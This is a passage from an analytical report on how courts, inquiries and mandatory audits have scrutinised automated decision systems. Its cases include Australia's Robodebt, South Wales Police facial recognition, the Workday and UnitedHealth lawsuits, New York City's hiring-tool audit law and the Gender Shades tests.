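The current US debate mostly concerns rules rather than individual claims. Lawyers disagree about what an agency must put in the administrative record if it used AI. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reported in August that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments and also plans to have AI draft rules. One supporter of the plan called detailed justifications "word salad", and Tech Policy Press reports that staff fear they would be left to proofread.

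In a 2026 symposium on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, one contribution lists what outsiders should ask an agency to disclose. The list includes the product and how the agency chose it, the data behind it, the prompts, the outputs, and how staff used and checked those outputs. The list resembles Cobbe and colleagues' stages, which run from commissioning to use. The contributors concede that existing disclosure duties may not cover every use of AI. Courts usually leave internal drafts out of the record, and an agency could argue that prompts are no different.

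In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Gilbert Orbea and Emily Froude of the legal organisation Democracy Forward want courts to look harder at an agency's use of AI in three situations: when Congress has left the agency broad value judgments, when the AI drafts or analyses instead of retrieving and summarising, and when the rule affects rights or safety. They see little need to probe a model if an expert used it to summarise documents and then checked the summaries.

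Another contribution to the symposium, Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, focuses on the finished rule. It argues that a court will strike down a rule that ignores key evidence or contradicts itself, whether or not the agency used AI, so prompts matter little. This argument works only if faults in the process are visible in the rule's text.

Some faults would not show in the preamble or the prompts. Suppose AI sorts 100,000 comments and wrongly files 300 serious objections as duplicates, so nobody at the agency reads them. The preamble looks thorough because staff answered every objection they saw. If staff had checked 1,000 comments at random, they would on average have found about three of the missing objections, enough to make them look for more. For this kind of use, a record of the check is more valuable than a transcript of the conversation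 with the software.

Some information may be unavailable to the agency. SweetREX, a government tool for reviewing regulations, runs mainly on Google's Gemini. The government is unlikely to know fully how Google trained Gemini, according to another post on Notice & Comment.

Agencies also differ in what they save. The US National Archives (NARA) advises that prompts are likely to be federal records if an agency captures them in its own system and circulates them or uses them for official purposes. An agency must preserve its federal records, but it doesn't necessarily have to show them to a court. Because the advice applies to prompts the agency has captured, staff who never save a prompt may leave nothing to preserve.

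### Why an office might prefer to record less

Detailed records can make an office that logs honestly look worse than one that logs nothing. In the worked example, the claimant's lawyer can use the timestamps to prove that the caseworker's review took 40 seconds. Without them, the benefits office could have told the tribunal simply that a caseworker had reviewed the claim. This disadvantage is a good reason to make the entries compulsory and to let a tribunal assume that an unrecorded check did not happen.

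The size of the log is also a problem, but how the office arranges it matters more. An office that makes 10,000 refusals a year and logs 60 entries for each creates 600,000 entries, many of them about people's health. Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording too much, and their proportionality test would exclude much of this. An office could also hide a damaging entry by handing over everything without an index. But a claimant needs only the few lines about her own case, and an auditor can search the rest by computer.

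Keeping too few records has caused worse problems in the past. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes US benefit systems whose decisions were hard to challenge because they kept no audit trail showing the reasons. In Arkansas, officials admitted in court that they did not know how the software that cut disabled people's home care worked. They had also missed errors that the claimants' side found. These are cases that reached court, and nobody has compared them with similar offices that kept good logs. Still, the claimants had no other way to learn the reasons for a decision, and recording a score and a threshold costs the office almost nothing.

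The argument for recording everything engineers write while they build a system is weaker, because an office may skip tests if a lawyer could later quote the bad results. An outside body could reduce that temptation by requiring every office to run and report a fixed set of tests, while letting engineers experiment without keeping each rough result for a court.

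## Automated decision systems that were challenged in court

Robodebt, an Australian scheme that kept raising debts after tribunal members had begun to reject them, is unusually well documented. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), obtained thousands of internal drafts, emails and legal opinions. These show what officials knew at each stage and how they dealt with reviewers, which court judgments seldom do.

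### How Robodebt calculated a debt

The Department of Human Services paid Australian welfare benefits, and the Department of Social Services set the policy. People who worked while on a benefit had to report their earnings every fortnight, because the law based each payment on that fortnight's income. Human Services could also get their annual income from the tax office. Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the reported earnings and the tax office's figure was a reason to investigate. Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that a compliance officer reviewed the file and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information.

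Robodebt replaced that step with income averaging. The software spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than the earnings the person had reported, the software treated the difference as hidden income, and the person had to prove otherwise.

Suppose a student earned $13,000 in the first half of a year, then earned nothing in the second half, when she claimed a benefit and correctly reported no income. The software would spread her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so she would seem to have hidden $500 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she would owe $3,250, plus a "recovery fee" of 10%, although the department had paid her correctly. Averaging causes no such error for someone on a steady wage, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

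### What officials knew before the launch

Human Services had strong warnings about calculating debts from averages. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* states that lawyers at Social Services advised in 2014 that such debts might not be consistent with the law. Human Services' own analysis that year found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand.

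After Social Services objected in January 2015, the departments could have asked Parliament to change the law, but a Human Services official instead removed the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from the draft proposal. In March, a Cabinet committee approved a version that promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Averaging remained part of the plan, which officials expected to save about $1 billion, so the internal check had changed only the document.

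A 2015 pilot gave another warning: about 60% of the people in it did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. This mattered because the department used the average when people did not respond. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped the brief.

### Hundreds of tribunal rulings with little effect

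Anyone who received a debt could appeal to a tribunal without paying a fee, but only after an internal review. By Kyrou's count, the tribunal questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted it in about 114. The first level of the tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions.

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made the most important ruling in March 2017. He had asked Human Services to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written submission left two of the questions unanswered. Carney held that averaging could not prove a debt, and told the department to recalculate this debt from actual pay records.

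If Human Services disagreed with a ruling against averaging, it could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, which usually publishes its decisions. Otherwise, it should have stopped averaging. Its lawyers found no grounds for appeal, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income, reasoning that some tribunal members accepted the method. It did not tell members hearing later cases about the rulings it had lost. In May 2018 an official advised against challenging another ruling because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

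This is an almost pure case of avoidance. Independent reviewers, in a free process, reached the right answer hundreds of times, but the department limited each answer to one person's debt.

Some of the people involved may not have planned this. According to The New Daily (2023), the official in charge of appeals admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read the March 2017 ruling. Neither department had a system for drawing general lessons from tribunal decisions. The May 2018 advice is harder to excuse, because whoever wrote it understood what an appeal would expose.

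The strategy was workable because few people appealed. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026), written by a former tribunal member, puts the total at 794,000 false debts raised against 526,000 people and estimates that about one in 2,000 reached external review. Human Services had already been told about the pattern, which an office receiving so little feedback could otherwise easily miss.

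The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began examining Robodebt in January 2017. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then sent it with a new, more favourable opinion and falsely said that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet the earlier concerns. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. Both departments cited that report in the scheme's defence for years. Because officials had misled the Ombudsman, the review protected Robodebt better than no review would have.

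### The court cases and the inquiry

In February 2019, Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Human Services recalculated it within a week. Government lawyers advised in March that she had good prospects of winning, but according to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging.

A second claimant, Deanna Amato, went to court in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that debts based on averaging alone were unlawful, and other counsel then advised that the government had no arguable defence to Amato's claim. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on that basis. Eight days later the Federal Court declared Amato's debt unlawful. The tribunal had reached much the same conclusion in private 32 months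 earlier.

The lawsuits affected the government before any judge ruled. To defend itself against Masterton's case, the department had to ask outside lawyers for a frank opinion of its chances, which led to the Solicitor-General's advice. The department had not needed such an opinion for a tribunal case that it did not attend.

The 2023 inquiry found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In the commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a deputy commissioner concluded that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. The deputy commissioner found that the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison and the former head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell,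 had not acted corruptly. There was too little admissible evidence to prosecute anyone. Officials were still waiting to learn the personal consequences of their conduct some ten years later, and consequences that come so late are a weak deterrent.

The public cost was much larger. Carney reports that the government had to repay or write off $1.75 billion, and that a further settlement, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026, brought the total to about $2.4 billion.

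### Reforms still unfinished in 2026

A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024 with powers that counter the tactics Human Services had used. It must publish decisions that involve significant legal conclusions, and it can compel a department to attend. A panel of senior members can issue guidance that other members must consider, and the president must tell ministers about systemic problems. Kyrou, the judge who led the tribunal, thought such powers would have exposed Robodebt by March 2017, though he accepted that the department could still have avoided a panel ruling.

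An early test gave a mixed result. In August 2024 the old tribunal ruled on income apportionment, another method of assigning earnings to fortnights. In October, Social Services announced that it would review the affected debts under its own reading of the law rather than the tribunal's, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) notes. The new tribunal's president referred the matter to the newly revived Administrative Review Council, which declined to hold an inquiry. But Social Services did state its disagreement publicly, and Carney credits officials with suspending recovery of the debts reasonably promptly.

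The Commonwealth Ombudsman also examined how four large agencies learn from tribunal cases. None had a public, agency-wide strategy for doing so, and the agencies made particularly little use of cases they settled.

Secrecy is the largest gap. The Royal Commission wanted agencies to publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require agencies to disclose that they automate significant decisions, but not to explain how the software works. The government also refused to end the automatic exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. A student with a false debt could learn that a computer had calculated it but might not find out that the calculation used her averaged income.

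### Facial recognition in South Wales

In 2017, South Wales Police began scanning faces in public places and comparing them with a watchlist. The force prepared assessments of the risks to privacy and the effects on equality. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued, believing the cameras had scanned him while he was shopping and again at a protest. The High Court found both assessments adequate in 2019, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

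The Court of Appeal held that the interference with people's privacy lacked a proper legal basis because the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The privacy assessment was based on the assumption that the right to privacy was not breached, so it did not cover the risks resulting from the breach.

British public bodies must consider whether a policy could disadvantage people because of their race or sex. The force failed this equality duty because it had never checked, directly or through an independent expert, whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The supplier treated details of the software's training data as a trade secret.

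An officer tried to supply the missing evidence on bias with figures from the system's use on the street. Of 188 alerts for men, 66% were false, compared with 82% of 102 alerts for women, but many of the false alerts were matches to just two women on the watchlist. The system also deleted every face that did not trigger an alert. This protected the privacy of passers-by, but it meant that nobody knew how many men and women had been scanned, which was needed to calculate an error rate. The court found that the police had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased, though it did not find that the software was biased.

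Written policy changed first, when the College of Policing, the profession's standards body, published national guidance on watchlists and locations in 2022. Practice changed when South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police had the National Physical Laboratory test the software with volunteers. In 2023 the laboratory reported no statistically significant difference in false matches by race or sex at the stricter settings, but at looser settings the software wrongly matched Black people more often. These results gave both forces a reason to keep to a strict setting, and they could not have worked out what that setting should be from a privacy assessment.

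Police did not apply the lesson to a separate tool, which searches police photographs after a crime and had not been challenged in court. The *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that the tool made many more false matches for Black and Asian people. Police chiefs had ordered a stricter setting, then reversed the order after forces complained that it produced fewer leads.

### Redesigned systems in Michigan and Idaho

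Michigan's unemployment agency made a mistake much like Robodebt's. In 2013 it introduced software that could spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, compare them with the worker's claims and issue a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the amount overpaid. The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, after people had begun to sue. It later reviewed 22,427 of those findings and reversed 93%.

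State law now forbids a finding of fraud based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. An employee must examine the facts and decide independently that the person acted intentionally. The agency can still use software to select people for investigation, which is roughly how Australia used tax data before Robodebt. But the agency also reversed about 44% of the findings in which staff had played some part, so a human check can leave many errors in place.

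Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When it cut many budgets in 2011, it would not reveal the formula, which it called a trade secret. The claimants in *K.W. v. Armstrong* obtained it through the court. Their lawyers learned that the state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it collected to build the formula because the records had gaps and errors. In 2016 a federal judge held that the method was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to a fair process.

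Idaho's settlement required the state to develop a new budget tool with input from the people whose care it would determine. The state also had to retest the tool's accuracy and explain budgets to participants in terms they could understand. Michigan's law required an employee to review the software's output before a decision was made, whereas Idaho's settlement addressed the quality of the calculation itself. An office that added only employee review could still give its staff inaccurate figures to approve.

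### Workday and the missing scores

Companies more often face lawsuits for damages. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to process job applications. He said that more than 100 of his applications through it had been rejected. In 2024 the judge allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Before that ruling, a software supplier might have expected only its customers to be sued over a hiring decision.

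In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The court must next decide whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject wider claims that might cover millions of applicants. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

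Several of Workday's arguments depend on what records exist. It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or ranked most of the 15,000. It also says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged contained no ages. No court has accepted these arguments, but if they succeed, a supplier will benefit from gaps in the kind of decision log that would have answered the question.

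Workday also says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. If employers reject 95 of every 100 older applicants without the feature and 97 with it, nearly everyone in both groups will report a rejection, even though the feature has cut an older applicant's chances by 40%. To detect such a drop, researchers would need complete rejection figures by age, preferably from the same employers before and after they switched the feature on.

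The company's other defence is that each customer configures the software and the customer's recruiters make the decisions. This may accurately describe how hiring works, but it also makes a group lawsuit harder, since a court might have to examine each employer separately. The filings are not enough to determine whether the expectation of litigation influenced this arrangement.

### Insurers and the patients who do not appeal

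Families of two deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023 over a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the estimates to stop paying for nursing care too early. UnitedHealth says the tool helps plan care and does not decide coverage.

According to the complaint, patients who appeal these refusals win about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 10,000 refusals lead to 20 appeals, and the insurer pays 18 of those claims. As with the veterans' appeals, the patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. But even if only 1,000 of the 10,000 refusals were wrong, at least 982 of those 1,000 claims would remain unpaid, so the prospect of an appeal gives the insurer little reason to improve the tool.

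A class action could change that calculation. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law displaced them, but let the breach of contract claim continue. The insurer's documents had told patients that doctors and clinical staff made coverage decisions, so the court could consider whether the company had kept that promise. An insurer that expects this kind of review could give its doctors more authority, or just rewrite the documents.

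Patients have brought a similar suit against Humana. Another suit, against Cigna, followed a report by the news organisation ProPublica that the company's doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim when they signed batches of refusals. In 2025, judges let parts of both cases continue without deciding whether software had caused wrong refusals.

Regulators moved faster than the courts. Since 2024, federal rules have required private Medicare plans to base decisions about medical need on the individual patient's circumstances. Under a California law that took effect in 2025, only a doctor or another qualified professional can refuse coverage on medical grounds. Insurers must follow these rules whether or not a patient wins a lawsuit, so it is hard to attribute any later change in their behaviour to the lawsuits.

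### Why a company might avoid a written test

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. An engineer's email about a failed bias test may become the claimant's best evidence, because it proves that the fault existed and that the company knew about it.

Legal privilege is the main exception to disclosure. It protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for expected litigation. Companies therefore often have lawyers commission sensitive tests. This can encourage engineers to look for faults openly, since they can do so without writing evidence for an opponent. But the company may lose the protection if it circulates the results widely or relies on them in court, so the engineers who could repair a fault may never see the full report.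 Privilege also does not cover the underlying facts, so claimants can still ask for the raw data and run their own test.

Suppose a supplier suspects that its insulin-dosing software makes dangerous mistakes for patients with kidney disease, and a repair would cost $300,000. It estimates a 5% chance of a lawsuit. It would expect to pay $2 million if the patients had to prove the fault themselves, but $5 million if they found a report proving that the supplier had known. Leaving out the cost of the test, its choices look like this:

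| Choice | Expected cost when claimants must find the fault | Expected cost when missing results count against the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Do not test | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Test, but do not repair | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Test and repair | $300,000 | $300,000 |

In the first column, a supplier that cares only about money does not test. The second column assumes that a stricter rule doubles the chance of a lawsuit to 10% and makes missing test results as expensive as bad ones. Under those assumptions, testing and repairing is the cheapest choice, though it would not be if the repair cost $600,000.

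US credit law offers another solution by letting a lender that tests itself for discrimination keep the results privileged, but only if it corrects any likely violation it finds. The privilege covers only tests that create new information, such as sending in people who pose as borrowers, and does not cover a statistical analysis of existing loan files. For an AI system, the statistical analysis would often be more useful.

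Nobody has measured how many companies skip tests for fear of legal discovery, and a company that did so is unlikely to record it. Robodebt offers evidence that officials can leave unwelcome legal advice in draft. In 2018 Social Services commissioned a legal opinion on income averaging from a law firm, which sent a draft in August. The department paid the bill but never had the opinion finalised, and more than a year later the scheme was still raising debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments either finalise such drafts within three months or record why they had not.

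### When withholding evidence becomes expensive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will soon change these incentives for claims over defective products. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. People who suffer harm must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but they do not have to prove that the maker was careless.

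A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the maker does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The maker can try to rebut the presumption, but that may be difficult without the withheld evidence.

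The directive moves the insulin supplier only partway from the first column of the table to the second. It penalises a company for withholding results that exist. A court can order the company to compile or organise information it already holds, but there is nothing to disclose if nobody ran the test. Two other presumptions partly close this gap. The court must presume a defect if the product failed to meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A supplier with no test results may find the second presumption hard to rebut.

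Most of the people in this section's cases could not use the directive, because it does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, such as a refused benefit or a job that went to someone else. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI liability law that would have helped such claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

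### What famous failures leave out

All these systems became well known because something went wrong, or because many people believed it had. Suppose 1,000 agencies plan automated systems and 300 of the designs contain a serious flaw. If fear of a lawsuit leads 290 of those agencies to fix the flaw before launch, the other ten may end up in court. If fear has no effect, all 300 flawed systems go into use, but only ten may attract a determined claimant and a good lawyer. A researcher who reads the court reports finds ten flawed systems either way, and cannot tell whether the expectation of litigation led agencies to fix the other 290.

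The cases are also unusual in their scale or backing. Robodebt affected half a million people, and Liberty, a large campaign group, supported the claimant in Bridges. A flawed system that harms 200 people in a small town may never reach a judge, so the cases cannot show how common each of the four responses to review is.

The European directive may allow a better study. Researchers could compare the testing of similar software launched shortly before and after 9 December 2026. They would have to account for launch timing, since a company with a poorly tested product has a reason to release it before the deadline.

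## What mandatory AI audits have produced so far

Courts usually examine a decision system only after someone who may have been harmed by it sues. A law can instead require an outsider to check the system every year, whether or not anyone complains. New York City was the first to do this for commercial AI, with Local Law 144, a 2021 law on hiring software.

Since 5 July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using an automated employment decision tool to hire or promote people unless an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates that they use the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, sets out these duties on its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

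### What the audit calculates

The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Suppose a tool screens 400 men and 300 women, and sends 120 of the men and 66 of the women to an interview. The selection rates are 30% for men and 22% for women. The impact ratio for women is their rate divided by the highest group's rate, or 22 / 30 = 0.73. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

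Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by US employment regulators, a ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 for its tool can keep using it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 65 of them are men, women are 54% as likely as men to get an interview.

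The calculation also does not measure how well the tool identifies people who would do the job well. A program that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1.0 in any large group, so it would get a better report than a tool that predicted performance accurately but had a ratio of 0.75. The audit does not cover age or disability, and it does not compare the tool with the human recruiters it assists, who may be more or less biased.

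### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

The first large check of compliance took place about four months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

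These numbers can't establish that any employer broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives its score half the weight in choosing whom to interview, while the other gives it 30% and puts more weight on a recruiter's opinion. Only the first employer needs an audit, and applicants can't see the weights.

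The law leaves each employer to decide whether it is covered, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision. *Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing on an employer's website. For example, the employer may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have had an audit done without publishing it. Only some of these are violations. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up enquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but, because of the law, not for jobs in New York. Avoiding the law in this way could have helped or hurt applicants, depending on what replaced the tool.

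The search had limits. The sample came largely from firms that had hired Cornell graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The follow-up enquiry found two more audits. But an audit that a trained searcher can't find in half an hour is unlikely to help many job seekers.

The published results were good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

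Selective publishing could produce this pattern without any improvement in the software. Suppose auditors test one tool at each of 100 employers and find a low ratio in 40. If 36 of those 40 employers withhold their results and everyone else publishes, the public sees 64 reports, of which only four (6%) show a low ratio. The same pattern would appear if employers had found low ratios and repaired their tools before publishing, as the law's supporters hoped. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need the first result of every audit, including the ones that employers withheld.

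Employers have a clear reason to withhold their audit results, and a lawyer might reasonably advise a client that breaking the audit law is safer than complying. At the maximum daily fine, one violation lasting a full year would cost $547,500, and the employer would pay only if the city noticed. A discrimination suit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.7 gives the claimant evidence to start with.

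### Negotiating over scope and data

For the companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 and read the 46 comments the city received on the last draft of its rules. Software suppliers had pressed for a narrower definition of the tools covered. Campaign groups wanted to remove the test of whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision, because it would let employers declare themselves exempt, but the city kept the test.

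One interviewee said the first hurdle was clients asking whether an audit was a good use of resources. If the client went ahead, the auditor often had to get the data from the software's supplier. The city can regulate employers within its borders, but the suppliers that build and run most of the software are usually elsewhere, and Local Law 144 places no duty on them. Some interviewees blamed non-disclosure agreements for the difficulty of getting data. One had to be "kind of aggressive" with a supplier to get the records for a proper audit.

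The city's guidance gave little detail about which records to use. The same interviewee pointed out that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows that gave "stellar results". Some clients provided little data until early figures suggested a problem, then provided more, perhaps hoping it would make the problem go away. Others had never recorded applicants' race or sex. Auditors sometimes inferred them from names, which the rules forbid, and one client assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the national population is.

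Interviewees also disagreed about what independence requires. Some thought helping a client improve its data made for a better audit. Others thought an assessor who gives advice can't then judge the result, and two pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. A few employers had used another department of their own company as the auditor because they considered it separate enough.

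Some auditors report benefits. One said the process had made clients think about responsible use of AI and had left each with a single document describing its system. The auditor said staff who had never had a say in how their company used AI could then see that they were entitled to one. Supporters of review hope for this kind of early thinking, but these reports come from people who sell audits, and nobody compared their clients with similar firms that had no audit.

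### How the city checked and what the state found

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

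The 17 are possible violations, not court findings. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that advises employers on these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. City staff had mostly not used their own investigation procedures or asked the city's technology office for help, so the gap is probably due more to how they looked for violations than to a dispute about the law.

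Reviewing the 32 companies was also a poor way to find the worst offenders, because all of them had published something. Employers that posted an audit exposed themselves to criticism that those publishing nothing avoided, much like the Chilean officers whose auctions gave auditors more to check.

For the majority of employers, which had published no audit, the city depended on complaints. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, let alone how much weight the employer gave it. Even when someone did call the city's hotline, the complaint could get lost. 75% of the state's test calls never reached the department, and the operator told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how many employers comply. *Null Compliance* had concluded that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint,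 but the state's auditors concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and check audits more thoroughly. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations the state had identified. The first two recommendations it declined were the most likely to reach employers that publish nothing.

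In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt were still warning employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk (*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). The department has since become more assertive in general. In October its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws (The Chief, *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, 2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them. Limited capacity was one of the department's excuses, so the next year or two should be a fairer test of whether it will look for employers that stay silent.

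Law firms' current advice shows part of the anticipatory effect. DLA Piper recommends keeping an organised record of audits and notices, and having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege. Cunningham and Witt recommend testing tools for discriminatory effects even where no law requires an audit, and recording how the employer responded to any it found. An employer could follow DLA Piper's advice without changing how it hires, but that would be harder with Cunningham and Witt's.

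Connecticut's law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but, unlike New York's, no bias audit. A court hearing a discrimination claim may still consider evidence that the employer tested for bias, which gives employers a possible defence if they test and the result is good.

*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination against applicants in New York, increased it or just made it harder to monitor. A better study would look at employers that use the same tool in several cities and compare their rejection rates by group in New York and elsewhere, before and after July 2023. It would need records that only the employers and suppliers hold.

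### Europe's audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem of scope. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission publishes a list of them. Each must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must recommend improvements unless the opinion is positive. The company then has a month to explain in writing how it will carry them out, or to justify refusing and say what it will do instead.

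The first reports came out in late 2024 and included both positive and negative conclusions, so auditors were willing to criticise the companies that paid them. The companies' written replies make it easier to follow up a recommendation than under Local Law 144, which requires no response to a bad result. But a reply only states what a company plans to do, and the company can complete a recommended step that makes little difference to users. Some steps involve only keeping better records of what the company already does.

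Before these audits began, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that platforms might capture their auditors, since a firm that depends on a few very large clients has reason to keep them happy. The Act limits this risk by banning fees that depend on the audit's result and restricting the other services an auditor may sell to the platform, but the platform still chooses its auditor. Auditors also have more room for judgment here than with an impact ratio, because a platform must reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children, and there is no agreed numerical threshold for reducing them enough.

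### When outsiders ran the test and named the companies

The best-known audit that was followed by better software was not legally required. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

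Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies the first study had not covered.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
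| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first study had released new versions and narrowed the gap. Because the outsiders had chosen the photographs and published every result, the companies could not pick favourable data or withhold bad results. Engineers could also repair the fault, and customers could easily understand it.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that being named prompted the other three companies to improve, but it is not conclusive. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they might also have improved from a worse start. The other three might have tuned their programs to a test they now knew, or already been developing better versions.

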